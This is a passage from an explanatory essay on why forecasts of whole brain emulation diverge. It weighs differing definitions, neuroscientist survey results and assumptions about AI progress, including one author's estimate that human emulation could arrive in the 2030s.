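The forecasters are predicting different things. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues defined an emulation as something that copies a brain's internal causes so closely that its behaviour would be "indistinguishable from the biological version". It has to keep the original's memories and go on learning. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic brains assembled from many animals, and he treats copying one person's memories and personality as a further, more speculative step. Igarashi estimates when a cell-level simulation will become feasible, which is an easier goal still. These differences explain how the neuroscientists can forecast an emulated worm, with 300 neurons, for 2045 while Schons expects an emulated fly, with 140,000, at least a decade earlier.

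AI forecasts are just as sensitive to the definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) discusses a survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that can do every task better than people, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Rewording a question without changing the definition moved answers by 10 to 15 years.

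Differing definitions don't explain all of the disagreement, because neuroscientists who answered the same question still disagreed widely. Memory specialists did not differ clearly from the rest on whether a preserved brain holds enough information to recover memories. Respondents gave a median probability of 40% that someone could in theory emulate an animal from its preserved brain alone. The median rose to 62% if recordings made while the animal was alive were also available. Many respondents evidently doubt that a map of the brain is enough, and a forecaster who shares that doubt has to allow time for recordings to improve.

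Forecasters also differ in how much they expect from AI. Schons allows for some acceleration but thinks laboratory work will limit it. The survey of neuroscientists had no section on AI, so we don't know what they assumed about it. They answered between August and October 2024, before much of the recent progress in AI. In the AI researchers' survey, the median forecast for human-level machines moved 13 years earlier between one round and the next. A new survey of neuroscientists might show a similar shift.

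*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* ties the date almost entirely to AI. Its author thinks a human emulation is unlikely before artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and that AGI will probably come within five to ten years. The author expects emulation to take at least about a year after that, and probably longer, with roughly $10 billion of equipment. On those assumptions, somebody could emulate a human brain in the 2030s, nearly a century before the neuroscientists' median. This is one person's estimate, and it requires AI to solve the problem of learning rules and someone to want a human emulation enough to pay for it when AI can already do the work.
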